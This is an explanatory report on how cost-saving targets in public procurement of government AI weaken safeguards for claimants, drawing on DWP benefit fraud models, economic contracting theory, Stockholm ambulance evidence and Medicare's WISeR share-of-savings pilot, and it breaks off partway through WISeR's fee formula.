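# How cost-saving targets in public procurement affect the safeguards in government AI

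## What does a government buy when it buys an AI system, and where do savings targets enter?

Public procurement is the purchase of goods and services by public bodies from outside suppliers. It amounts to about 13% of GDP in OECD countries, according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. These purchases now include artificial intelligence (AI) and other automated decision systems, which tax offices, benefit agencies and health programmes use to sort applications, choose cases for inspection and work out what a person should receive. Governments often buy these systems to save money. A savings target is the amount that officials expect a purchase to save, as written into a budget, a business case or a contract.

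Along with software, the vendor (the company that supplies the system or a service that relies on it) typically provides hosting, a connection to the agency's records, training and updates, and sometimes staff to handle cases. Safeguards are properties that protect the people whose cases pass through the system. The main ones are fairness, contestability and monitoring. Whether a purchase includes any of them depends on what the agency asks for and pays for.

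### A system that flags benefit claims

Since May 2022, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model, software that learns patterns from past cases, to pick out requests for Universal Credit advances that may contain fraud or error. New claimants can request an advance if they cannot wait for their first payment. The model scores the requests, and those with a high score go to a caseworker. Payment pauses until the caseworker responds. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record, lists no third party, so DWP had no vendor to bargain with. An agency that bought the same system would have to secure by contract much of what DWP does for itself.

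Fairness means that the system's errors and burdens do not fall unjustifiably harder on some groups than on others. A flag is a burden even if the claim is sound, because the claimant has to find more evidence and wait longer, by a median of one day. DWP tests for fairness by comparing, for each group, how often the model flags requests with how often caseworkers then confirm fraud in the flagged ones. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports that in 2024-25 the model flagged too many requests from people aged 45 and over, and from people who were not UK nationals. DWP concluded that it was still reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model. It could test only age, out of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its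 optional equality questionnaire. A contract can require the vendor to give the agency test data and error counts for each group, but the vendor cannot supply questionnaire answers that nobody collected, and the agency has to judge whether a disparity is justifiable.

Contestability means that an affected person can learn of a decision and its reasons, challenge it, and have it corrected in time. For an advance, a correction that arrives after the first regular payment is nearly worthless. The vendor has to build software that records why it flagged a claim, in terms the agency can put in a letter, and that lets staff correct a wrong entry and run the claim again. The agency has to send the notice, staff the appeals and keep the power to reverse the outcome. At DWP, a person makes every payment decision, and claimants can appeal in the ordinary way. Caseworkers do not know whether a referral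 came from the model, which keeps them from deferring to its score but also means they cannot tell the claimant why the system picked the case.

Monitoring means measuring errors, harms and changes in performance after a system goes into use, and acting on them. DWP mixes randomly chosen requests with those its model flags, and by that comparison the model is about three times as effective as chance at identifying fraud risk. DWP retrains the model if performance falls significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. A vendor would have to provide logs of every score and model version, access for auditors, and staff who can repair the model. The agency needs its own staff to interpret the results, and the authority to switch the system off. The OECD warns that public bodies without enough information on how a system works and what data it was trained on end up with systems they cannot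 maintain or monitor independently.

DWP's fairness and performance tests both treat the caseworker's verdict as correct, and the same verdicts feed back into the model. A caseworker who wrongly rejects a request therefore makes the model look better.

### From business case to renewal

A purchase starts with a business case, in which the agency's managers argue that the system is worth its cost. A finance ministry or budget office then decides whether to release the money. A savings target can be the reason for the spending. According to the National Audit Office, the UK government has earmarked £6.7 billion for DWP's work on fraud and error between 2020-21 and 2028-29 on the basis that it will lower benefit spending, and the official budget forecasts already include that saving. Once a forecast includes a saving, someone has to make up any shortfall. Staff for appeals and monitoring are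 then easy to cut, because a business case shows them only as costs.

Policy, IT and procurement officials next write the specification, which describes what the system has to do. They can turn the savings target into a requirement to process a certain number of claims with fewer staff. They can also leave out fairness requirements. If the specification does not require error rates by group, no bidder has to produce them.

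The procurement office then decides how to find a vendor. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) describes the routes open to a US state: a competitive tender, an exemption for emergencies or for goods with a single supplier, or a cooperative agreement, under which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. Cooperative buying cuts administrative costs. More than four in five of the state AI contracts in a dataset from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, went through one cooperative programme, NASPO ValuePoint. A state that joins such an agreement avoids running its own tender, but it also inherits any gaps in the terms the first state negotiated. For example, its appeal rules may call for written reasons that the shared contract does not require the vendor to supply.

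Where vendors compete, a panel of officials scores the bids on price and technical merit. Giving heavy weight to price or promised savings disadvantages a bidder that has budgeted for testing how the system performs for different groups of people, or for staff to answer auditors.

Procurement officers and lawyers settle the contract. At this stage, the savings target may become a payment formula or a performance indicator, a measure the agency uses to judge the vendor, such as calls answered within five minutes. How much the agency can still add depends on the product. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a public procurement guide, advises buyers of off-the-shelf products to check the vendor's standard licence terms against their own requirements, while buyers of customised systems can write their requirements into the contract. It also cautions that unrealistic demands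 on transparency or accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail. Weak disclosure terms especially hurt contestability. Kim and Kesari report that an Idaho agency refused to reveal its formula for allocating benefits, arguing that it was a vendor's trade secret.

Before the system goes live, the official who owns the project signs off an acceptance test. At this stage the savings target usually takes the form of a deadline. If the budget counts savings from April, a test that runs into June loses two months of savings. The slow part of the test, which checks errors on real claims across groups, is most at risk. During operation, line managers decide how many people review flags, answer complaints and read the logs. Those jobs may already have been cut from the budget on the assumption that the software would replace them, which leaves little monitoring or contestability in practice.

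The agency's leadership and its procurement office become involved again when the contract comes up for renewal, often after a long interval. The average contract in the dataset that Kim and Kesari used ran for seven years. By then the savings are part of the baseline budget, so dropping the system looks like new spending. The vendor may also hold the rights to the performance data that the agency would need to judge the system or switch to a competitor. Kim and Kesari want a rule of "no test, no renewal" and shorter contracts.

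### Ways to pay

The payment terms determine how directly a savings target affects the vendor. The table gives invented figures for an agency that buys the claim-flagging system.

| Way of paying | What the agency pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | An agreed system or service | £1 million for a working system, whatever it costs the vendor |
| Cost reimbursement | The vendor's allowable costs, usually with a fee on top | Developers' hours and computing bills, plus 8% |
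| Price per use | Volume | 50p for each claim that the system scores |
| Performance-based contract | Measured results | Full payment only if caseworkers confirm at least a quarter of the flags |
| Share-of-savings contract | A percentage of the public money that the agency credits the vendor's work with saving | 10% of the payments that the agency stops |

Many contracts combine several of these. A savings target can lower even a fixed price, since the agency is unlikely to pay more for a system than it hopes to save. A share-of-savings contract links price and savings more directly, because the vendor's pay depends on what the agency counts as savings.

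### Booked savings and correct savings

Booked savings are the savings an agency counts. Correct savings come only from payments the agency should not have made. The difference is largely wrongful refusals, where the agency stops or denies a payment to someone entitled to it.

Suppose the flagging system leads an agency to stop 300 payments, each of which would have cost £1,000 over the following year, and 60 of the 300 people were entitled to the money. The agency books savings of £300,000, but its correct savings are £240,000. A vendor paid 10% of booked savings earns £30,000, including £6,000 from wrongful refusals. If 20 of the 60 people then appeal and win, and the agency adjusts its accounts, booked savings fall to £280,000 and the vendor's fee falls by £2,000, while correct savings stay the same. A working appeal route therefore lowers the savings that managers report without reducing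 the savings that the public should want.

Real accounting is less transparent than this. DWP adds the overpayments it has found, reduced to allow for debt it will never recover, to an estimate of the future overpayments it has prevented, which depends on how long it assumes each would have continued. It also includes an allowance for people it suspects closed their claims because a check had begun. Some of these people presumably knew they were not entitled, but others may have been entitled and given up, and the allowance does not appear to distinguish between them. DWP revised these assumptions in 2023-24, and the National Audit Office notes that overpayments detected from 2024-25 onwards add more to reported savings as a result. Reported savings rose from £1.35 billion in 2023-24 to £2.0 billion in 2024-25, against a target of £1.7 billion, and the revised assumptions probably account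 for part of that rise.

There is good evidence that much of the saving is real. DWP separately estimates fraud and error by checking a random sample of cases, and by that estimate the share of Universal Credit spending it overpaid fell from 12.4% to 9.7% in a year. But a lower overpayment rate does not rule out wrongful refusals, so to measure savings from correct decisions, an agency would also have to re-examine a sample of the payments it stopped.

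The flagging model itself accounts for very little of the savings. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that DWP's top official told MPs the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from around 7,000 flagged requests that staff rejected. DWP has no separate figure for the model's cost.

### Why rule-based systems belong in the picture

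DWP's larger programme, Targeted Case Review, chooses claims using simple business rules (conditions officials set in advance) and some random selection, not machine learning. Thousands of reviewers then check the claims. About 2,600 of these reviewers work for an outside company, TP (formerly Teleperformance), which must pass any decision on entitlement to civil servants. Claimants have two weeks to send evidence, and their payments may be suspended if it is late.

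By March 2025 the programme had reviewed 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million, at a cost of around £358 million. The savings were 11% higher than DWP expected, but only 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect, compared with the 24% DWP had planned for, so four in five needed no correction. The programme's overall savings target has grown from £2 billion by 2026-27 to £13.6 billion by March 2030.

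Many of the best-documented failures likewise involve written rules or data matching, the comparison of records from different databases. One is MiDAS, an unemployment insurance system that wrongly accused more than 34,000 people in Michigan of fraud between 2013 and 2015, according to Kim and Kesari. These cases are relevant to AI purchases because the business case, payment formula, notice to the claimant and appeal desk are much the same whichever technique flags the claim. With machine learning, though, there may be no written rule to cite as a reason, and each retraining can change who gets flagged. Rule-based cases are therefore a fair guide to the influence of savings targets, but they probably understate how hard it is for an agency to explain and monitor a machine-learning system.

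### Savings targets in current budgets

The UK government's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* (2025) set targets that add up to almost £14 billion a year by 2028-29. Of DWP's £312 million total, more than half (£177 million a year) is to come from digital improvements that include AI. The environment department expects £7 million a year from using AI and automation in registration, licensing and approvals, and the Treasury lists £6 million under "AI and automation". The energy department's £19 million from AI in everyday staff work is "non cash-releasing", meaning it frees time but not money. The plans count all of these as efficiencies, which they define as more output for the same input or the same output for less. A claim decided with fewer checks would count as the same output unless someone also measured the quality of the decision.

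These budgets already rely on the savings. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, points out that ministers are factoring in efficiencies of 4% of day-to-day spending by 2028-29, with 13.1% at the tax authority. In October 2026, in *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures*, it called on the chancellor to back up past savings by publishing as much detail as the previous government had.

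Canada's targets are more closely tied to decisions about individuals. The Government of Canada's *Comprehensive expenditure review* (2025), an annex to that year's budget, sets out plans for the revenue agency to use AI and automation in compliance and debt collection, including parts of its risk scoring. The government expects the wider reinvestment to improve public finances by $1.1 billion a year from 2028-29. The federal employment department is to use more AI as it works towards savings of up to 15% over three years. Pringle (2026) reports in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* that the following budget put $1 billion over five years into government technology projects, while the government stayed on course to shrink the public service by 10% by 2029.

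The Dutch government has set savings targets for an AI-led overhaul before presenting its plans for the AI, which the cabinet will do early in 2027. The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026) reports that the government wants to save €900 million a year by 2027 and €3.5 billion by 2035, with ministries, inspectorates and agencies bearing most of the cuts.

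## Why might paying for savings weaken safeguards?

Two economic models from the 1990s suggest how a savings target can weaken safeguards even if nobody means any harm. They were developed with prisons, schools and sales staff in mind, but both start from the problem that a buyer can check only part of what it pays for, which is also true of AI purchases.

### Cutting what the contract leaves out

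Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argued in *The Proper Scope of Government* that whether a government should run a service itself or hire a contractor depends on how much the contract can specify. A prison contract can set the number of meals and their calories, for example, but it can't easily specify exactly when a guard may use force. Whoever controls the prison decides what the contract leaves open.

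In the model, a manager puts effort worth e into cutting costs. This saves c(e), but it also lowers the quality of the service by an amount worth b(e) to the public. Each further pound of effort saves less than the one before. Society does best if the manager stops at the point where

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

Here c′(e) is the saving from one more pound of effort, and b′(e) is the quality that the same pound destroys. A private contractor keeps the saving and does not bear the loss of quality, so it carries on until

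c′(e) = 1

The contractor therefore cuts too much without breaking the contract. To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose that effort worth £e thousand saves £20√e thousand and destroys quality worth £e thousand.

| Who decides | Effort | Costs saved | Quality lost | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who weighs everything | £25,000 | £100,000 | £25,000 | £50,000 |
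| Private contractor | £100,000 | £200,000 | £100,000 | £0 |
| Public employee | £11,000 | £67,000 | £11,000 | £44,000 |

The public employee cuts less because the government must approve any change and, in this model, cares about quality. The employee and the government then share the gain, and the employee stops where (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1. Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gain that the government could not obtain without this particular employee. In the table, λ is 1. With a lower value, the employee would cut even less.

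Contractors have a stronger incentive than public employees to improve quality. A contractor with a good idea can bargain for a higher price and expects to receive half of what the idea is worth, while an employee whom the government can replace receives less. Hart and colleagues conclude that contracting out always lowers costs but may raise or lower quality. They favour contractors for rubbish collection, where cutting costs does little damage, and public staff for maximum-security prisons.

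A fixed-price contract for a claim-flagging system fits the model well. The vendor can save money by testing fewer groups, keeping less detailed logs or sending every claimant the same vague letter. If the specification does not cover these things, the vendor keeps the saving and claimants bear the loss. A share-of-savings contract fits only by analogy, because Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides cannot contract to share costs or revenues. The reasoning still applies, though, because the vendor earns a percentage of each pound the agency records as savings, while the harm to a person whose payment the system wrongly stops does not appear in the vendor's accounts.

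The model also assumes that an extra pound spent on effort never destroys more value than it saves. This can be false when claims are wrongly refused. The money withheld belonged to the claimant, so the public gains nothing from the refusal itself, and the claimant may also fall behind on rent. In such cases, the contractor's stopping point is worse than the table suggests.

### Rewarding the task that can be measured

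Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied people who divide their time between several tasks. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. The bonus would make teachers work harder on the basic skills in the test, but it might also take time away from creative thinking, which the test does not cover. Critics of the proposal preferred a fixed wage, and the paper works out when a fixed wage would be better.

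Suppose that a worker receives a fixed sum plus an amount α for each unit of measured output, and that nobody can measure the second task at all. If the worker does some of both, the best rate for the employer is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The C terms describe how quickly extra work becomes burdensome. When the tasks compete for time, C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. The denominator lowers the rate further if the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measurement is noisy (σ²).

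In a simple example, a vendor's analysts either look for suspect claims or check for wrongful refusals, and each extra hour on suspect claims displaces half an hour of checking. An hour spent on suspect claims is worth £50 to the agency. If an hour of checking is worth £80, the displaced half hour is worth £40, so the top line of the formula is £50 − £40 = £10 and the incentive should be weak. If an hour of checking is worth £100, the best incentive is zero. Above that it is negative, so the agency would do better to penalise the output it can measure. Strong incentives are safer when work on one task makes the other easier, for instance when the records that reveal an overpayment also make it easier to explain the decision.

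Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result for work that is worthless unless the unmeasured task gets some attention. If the worker can switch freely between tasks, even a small bonus leads the worker to put all their effort into the measured task, because only time spent there earns the bonus. A fixed wage is then best, even if the worker does not mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and divide their time as the employer asks. This assumption fits salaried caseworkers better than a company whose owners expect a profit from every hour.

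The paper also proposes giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentive pay, and the rest to another, with weaker incentives. An agency could, for example, hire a vendor to find suspect claims and assign appeals to someone else. This helps only partly, because the people who hear appeals still depend on the vendor's records. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that output and quality sometimes cannot be separated.

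### Evidence from ambulances

The best field test of these ideas comes from ambulances in Stockholm County, a service with no automated decisions. Between 2009 and 2016, private and public ambulances both served the county, and dispatchers assigned them without regard to ownership. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, compared patients who called from the same residential block, so the ambulance each patient got depended mainly on which was free and nearby.

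The county measured response times and could fine firms for slow ones, but no payment or fine depended on mortality. Private crews responded to a dispatch 8% faster and reached the patient 7% faster. But their patients were 1.4% more likely to die within three years, which adds up to about 420 more deaths for each year of service.

Private crews left 32% more patients at home and judged patients to be less ill on average, although the patients were similar. The firms earned nothing extra by leaving people at home. Knutsson and Tyrefors instead point to staffing, because the private firms relied more on long hours, overtime and temporary staff, and gave less on-the-job training. By a conservative estimate, the lost years of healthy life were worth a quarter of the service's total cost, considerably more than outsourcing saved.

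A patient wrongly left at home, like a wrongful refusal of benefits, does not show up in the contractor's figures unless someone goes back to check. The comparison has limits, since ambulance crews make medical judgements in minutes and an agency can revisit a benefit decision later. Other evidence on outsourced care is mixed. Knutsson and Tyrefors cite a study in which private nursing homes in Sweden had lower mortality than public ones, and suggest the difference may lie in whether people can choose their provider. People claiming benefits cannot choose which vendor's system scores their claims.

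### An appeals route that costs the vendor money

In a hypothetical case that combines the two kinds of incentive, a vendor's system leads an agency to stop 10,000 payments of £2,000 each, worth £20 million in total. The agency should have made 3,000 of these payments. The vendor earns 10% of the value of the payments that stay stopped after appeals. It can leave the appeals route as it is, or spend £300,000 on clearer letters, better case records and staff to answer questions. In this example, only people who were entitled to the money win their appeals.

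| | Weaker appeals route | Better appeals route |
|---|---|---|
| People who appeal and win | 600 | 1,800 |
| Wrongful refusals left in place | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Booked savings | £18.8 million | £16.4 million |
| Vendor's fee | £1.88 million | £1.64 million |
| Vendor's extra cost | none | £0.3 million |
| Correct savings | £14 million | £14 million |

The better route returns £2.4 million to 1,200 people and leaves the vendor £540,000 worse off. The vendor loses £300,000 to the bill and £240,000 through its share-of-savings fee. The bill would also discourage a vendor on a fixed price. If the agency offered to pay it in full, the fixed-price vendor would have no reason to object, but the vendor paid a share of savings would still lose £240,000. A different payment formula could change that loss.

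Like the vendor, the agency's managers have an incentive to choose the weaker route. If their budget assumes savings of £18 million, the weaker route puts them £800,000 above target and the better one leaves them £1.6 million short, even though correct savings are the same in both cases.

The numbers of successful appeals in the table are within a realistic range. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private insurers that provide Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. At those rates, about 930 of 10,000 refusals would be overturned, which is between the table's two columns. KFF notes that a successful appeal does not always mean the insurer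 made a mistake, because the original request may have lacked a document. The figures also don't show how many of the people who never appealed would have won.

### Which safeguards would go first

The two models suggest that a vendor's incentive to deliver a safeguard depends on whether the buyer can verify it and whether it raises or lowers booked savings. A vendor has most reason to deliver safeguards that the buyer can verify and that add to savings, and least reason to deliver those that the buyer cannot verify and that reduce the vendor's fee. The table rates the three safeguards on both factors, with security and detection accuracy included for comparison. Neither paper ranks safeguards, so the order is an inference from the models.

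| Expected order of loss | Can the buyer verify it? | Effect on booked savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring for wrongful refusals | Hardly, unless the buyer re-examines cases itself | Lowers them when errors come to light and the agency corrects them |
| 2. Contestability in practice | Partly: letters and deadlines are easy to check, useful reasons and open-minded reviews are not | Lowers them with each successful challenge |
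| 3. Fairness between groups | Partly: the buyer needs data on each group and a reliable check of the decisions | Can go either way |
| 4. Security against intruders | Largely: outside experts can test the system | Little, though a breach could halt the system |
| 5. Accuracy in detecting incorrect payments | Largely: the buyer can compare flagged cases with a random sample | Raises them |

Monitoring for wrongful refusals is likely to be the first safeguard cut, because its absence is hard to notice. A vendor that doesn't check for wrongful refusals will report none, even if there are many. The vendor will probably keep monitoring for missed fraud and system failures, since that protects the savings. The agency may therefore receive a dashboard full of data that shows nothing about people who were denied money they were due.

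Contestability is more visible, because claimants complain if they cannot appeal at all and the law often gives them a right to appeal. The vendor will probably provide a form, a telephone number and a deadline. It is much harder to write a contract that ensures claimants can understand the reasons for a decision and the reviewer takes a fresh look.

Published figures can be too incomplete for the buyer to interpret. Since March 2026, insurers in several US federal programmes have had to publish the percentage of appealed refusals that they reversed, but not the number of appeals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that an insurer reporting 0% does not have to disclose whether it rejected every appeal or received none.

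The savings motive can support fairness or weaken it. If a system flags too many people from one group and caseworkers then clear them, the flags waste staff time. Fixing the disparity would free caseworkers for more productive cases, as may have been true of DWP's excess flags on people aged 45 and over. But if people in a group lose payments because illness or poor literacy keeps them from answering a request for evidence, those refusals count as savings. A model trained on the results may even flag the group more often. Correcting the unfairness would then lower the vendor's fee.

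Detection accuracy also involves both finding incorrect payments and not flagging people who are entitled to payment. A vendor paid a share of savings earns more by finding more incorrect payments, so that part should improve. It gains from sparing entitled people only if their refusals would otherwise be reversed or the flags would waste time. The word "accuracy" in a tender can therefore cover both something the vendor wants to provide and something that costs it money.

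Security is less certain than the table implies, because a test finds only some weaknesses and a vendor can neglect security between tests. Still, the buyer can hire somebody to attack the system, and protecting it reduces booked savings only slightly. The inference would be wrong if vendors on savings-based pay often neglected security while delivering usable appeals and regular checks for wrongful refusals.

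### Reputation and repeat business

A vendor that harms claimants may lose future contracts, and there is good evidence that this threat can work. In 2007, after several fatal accidents, Acea, which supplies electricity and water around Rome, began a new audit of the contractors who maintained its power grid. Inspectors checked 136 safety and quality items on site. Acea then told the contractors that their audit scores would count for 25% of the decision when it awarded future contracts, and price for the other 75%.

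*Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) reports that contractors complied with only 25% of the audited items before the announcement. Compliance rose to more than 80% before the first auction under the new rules, and later to about 90%. Power cuts became rarer and shorter, and Acea paid essentially no more for the work. But the improvement cost the contractors a good deal, and their opposition eventually led Acea to drop the scoring rule.

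The contractors improved most on the items that carried the most weight, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict. Inspectors could see those items by visiting a building site. To get a comparable score for a claim-flagging system, somebody would have to reopen a sample of stopped payments. Andreyanov and colleagues see their results as evidence that reputation and quality checks reinforce each other. Under a reputation scheme without those checks, monitoring for wrongful refusals would still be the safeguard most likely to be lost.

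US federal agencies already have to rate contractors on larger contracts and consider those ratings in many later awards. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the “Past Performance” of Federal Contractors* lists product quality, timeliness and efforts to control costs among the factors officials must assess. But an official can lower a contractor's rating for wrongful refusals only if the agency has found them.

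Repeat business could even weaken safeguards further, because the managers who recommend a renewal often have to meet the savings target themselves. In the appeals example, they meet the target with the vendor that offers the weaker appeals route and miss it with its rival. Hart and colleagues note that a government with many similar contractors can replace a bad one, but their main model assumes that the government and the contractor are at least partly locked in. State AI contracts that run for an average of seven years come close to that assumption.

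Rating schemes can also discourage suppliers with no record from bidding, which weakens the threat that the current supplier will be replaced. *Past performance and entry in procurement* (Butler, Carbone and colleagues, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which some past-performance rules kept new suppliers out, while better-designed rules could improve the results.

### Legal liability

The threat of lawsuits gives a vendor enough financial reason to correct wrongful refusals only if it expects to pay more in damages than the corrections would cost. In the appeals example, the better route costs the vendor £540,000 and corrects 1,200 more wrongful refusals, or £450 for each. The vendor would therefore have to expect to pay more than £450, on average, for each person left without their money. If one in 50 of them sued and won, the average award would have to exceed £22,500, more than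 eleven times the payment at stake. A claimant who never received a clear reason for a refusal will also find it harder to sue, as well as to appeal.

Contractual fines have the same problem. Stockholm County capped its fines on ambulance firms at 3% of the contract's value. If a similar cap applied to the vendor in the example, and its fee were treated as the contract's value, the vendor would risk about £56,000 in fines by keeping an appeals route that earns it £540,000 more.

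Detailed rules do help. Hart and colleagues observe that a written manual lets prisoners complain or sue when staff break it. But somebody also has to enforce the contract. They describe a private immigration detention centre in New Jersey whose operator, ESMOR, won the work by bidding far below a competitor. ESMOR failed to give its guards the training the contract required, the government did too little to enforce the terms, and a riot broke out in June 1995.

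Automatic outside review may work better than waiting for lawsuits. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF found that the largest of these insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. Neither of those programmes has automatic outside review. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers look at appeals more carefully when they know an outsider may check them. The programmes differ in other ways, so the review is only one possible explanation for the difference.

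### Professional norms

Many of the people who design or run these systems would object to taking money from someone who is entitled to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for such motives by assuming that teachers will teach some creative thinking without a bonus. In their model, though, these motives have the most influence under a fixed wage, and strong financial incentives for measured output can displace unrewarded work.

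Professional norms did not close the gap in Stockholm. The county could fine a firm that sent out a crew without a specialist nurse, so private crews had professional training and duties. But their employers still decided their hours, how much training they received and how often temporary staff filled in. A conscientious analyst at an AI vendor is in a similar position if the company does not budget for the test the analyst wants to run.

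Automation may also reduce the number of people whose conscience can affect a decision. A caseworker with doubts can telephone a claimant before stopping a payment, but software that stops payments automatically applies the same threshold to every case, and the people who chose that threshold may never see a case. Not-for-profit suppliers might partly help, since they have less to gain from cutting what the contract does not specify. Knutsson and Tyrefors raise this possibility for ambulances but could not test it because no not-for-profit firms competed in Stockholm.

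### Would the agency do any better itself?

Public agencies short of money cut the same safeguards as vendors do, which is the most difficult objection to blaming vendors. Australia's government ran Robodebt, a rule-based scheme for recovering welfare payments, in-house. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions also once used an internal measure that seemed to reward weak processes for challenging decisions.

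Since 2013, people who disagree with a DWP benefit decision have had to ask DWP to reconsider it before they can go to a tribunal. The Independent's *Department for Work and Pensions 'has outrageous target'* reported that DWP had a "key performance indicator" to uphold 80% of the original decisions. Staff upheld 87.5% in the year to March 2017, according to politics.co.uk's *Outrageous interference with rule of law* (2017).

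DWP denied that this was a target. Buscombe (2018), in *Social Security Benefits*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, said the figure helped the department find where original decisions might be poor, and that DWP had stopped using it because of the confusion. Another official answer, on the website Parallel Parliament, put the rate at 81.9% for April to October 2017.

The department's explanation is plausible, because a low rate would suggest that many first decisions were wrong. But reviewers could also raise the rate by upholding more decisions, including bad ones. Neither the indicator nor the rates prove that anyone did so. The measure had no savings target and involved no vendor, and staff rather than software carried out the reviews.

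The model of Hart and colleagues is kinder to in-house provision because it assumes a government that cares about quality. Suppose instead that the manager's superiors look only at savings. The employee's condition becomes (λ/2)c′(e) = 1, and in the earlier example effort on cost-cutting rises from £11,000 to £25,000. That is still far below the contractor's £100,000, because the employee keeps at most half of the gain. (It also happens to be the ideal amount with these particular figures.)

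This protection depends on public managers having weak incentives. Hart and colleagues trace those incentives partly to how easily a government can replace its employees. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* instead attributes them to public managers' lack of control over their operations and the government's tendency to rescue them when they overspend. If that is right, a finance ministry that deducts the expected savings from a budget in advance, and refuses to make up any shortfall, could lead an in-house manager to behave more like the contractor.

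A savings target can therefore weaken safeguards without a vendor. A vendor probably makes the problem worse, because it keeps money that a public manager would not and because the agency sees less of the vendor's work. Using a vendor also makes changes during the contract more expensive. If the agency in the appeals example decided halfway through that it wanted the better route, its own staff could provide it for £300,000, while a vendor would want at least £540,000 to agree. But booked savings would fall by £2.4 million in both cases, so a manager with an £18 million target would have the same reason to refuse.

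## What happens when AI vendors are paid a share of Medicare savings?

In January 2026, the US government began paying technology companies a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse treatments. Six companies use AI to help decide whether patients in six states need certain procedures. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, runs until the end of 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has published the payment formula, so one can calculate what a vendor earns from a wrongful refusal.

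WISeR applies to Original Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly rather than through a private insurer. The six pilot states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington) have one in five Original Medicare patients, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Before the pilot, doctors in Original Medicare seldom needed prior authorization (approval before treatment). In the pilot's first year, the vendors review 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees and, in some regions, skin substitutes for wounds.

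### Why Medicare wanted more checks

Original Medicare pays for each service, so doctors can earn more by providing more. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on low-value services, which have little benefit or have risks that outweigh their benefits. Unnecessary treatment also hurts patients. One study that CMS cites linked care from providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse to as many as 6,700 premature deaths. CMS also says that waste makes up about 25% of US health spending, but that estimate covers every kind of waste, so it can't be used to judge how many requests a vendor should refuse.

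CMS already had evidence that prior authorization could save money without paying vendors a share of the savings. Medicare required it for a short list of services. Half-yearly spending on five of them, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, fell from $51 million to $35 million between late 2019 and late 2023. An evaluation of a similar scheme for scheduled ambulance journeys found no increase in emergency care, hospital admissions or deaths.

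Medicare's usual contractors, private insurers that process claims in each region, handle these older schemes. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, explains that CMS pays these contractors according to what their reviews cost. A refusal earns them nothing extra. WISeR vendors apply the same coverage rules, but they bear their own costs and earn money only from refusals. (Medicare also uses recovery auditors, who earn a share of the overpayments they recover, but they review claims only after Medicare has paid.)

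### How a request becomes a refusal

CMS announced the vendors in November 2025, one for each state: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. They may use AI, machine learning or "algorithmic decision logic", which could consist of written rules. Little is public about which techniques each vendor uses, so particular refusals can't be attributed to machine learning.

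Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor who plans one of the treatments sends the patient's records to the vendor, directly or through the usual contractor. The vendor dismisses requests that lack basic details, without considering medical need. It checks the rest against Medicare's coverage rules and should normally answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient's life or health. Software alone may approve a request, but a clinician must review every refusal.

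After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the vendor's clinicians. The doctor can also provide the treatment and bill Medicare. The usual contractor must then reject the bill, and the patient or doctor can formally appeal only after that rejection. Somebody therefore has to risk paying for the treatment before anyone outside the vendor will consider an appeal.

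Doctors may skip prior authorization, but the vendor then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it. The doctor has 45 days to send the records. GAO points out that this is a large change, since fewer than 1% of Medicare claims used to get a manual review.

### How CMS calculates the fee

For each refusal that qualifies, the vendor's fee is

fee = B × (1 − D) × 0.25 × Q

B is the regional benchmark, the average Medicare paid for the same treatment in the same state. CMS calculates it from approved claims from the previous 12 months, adjusted to current prices. The benchmark includes most other services provided on the same day but leaves out the patient's share of the bill.

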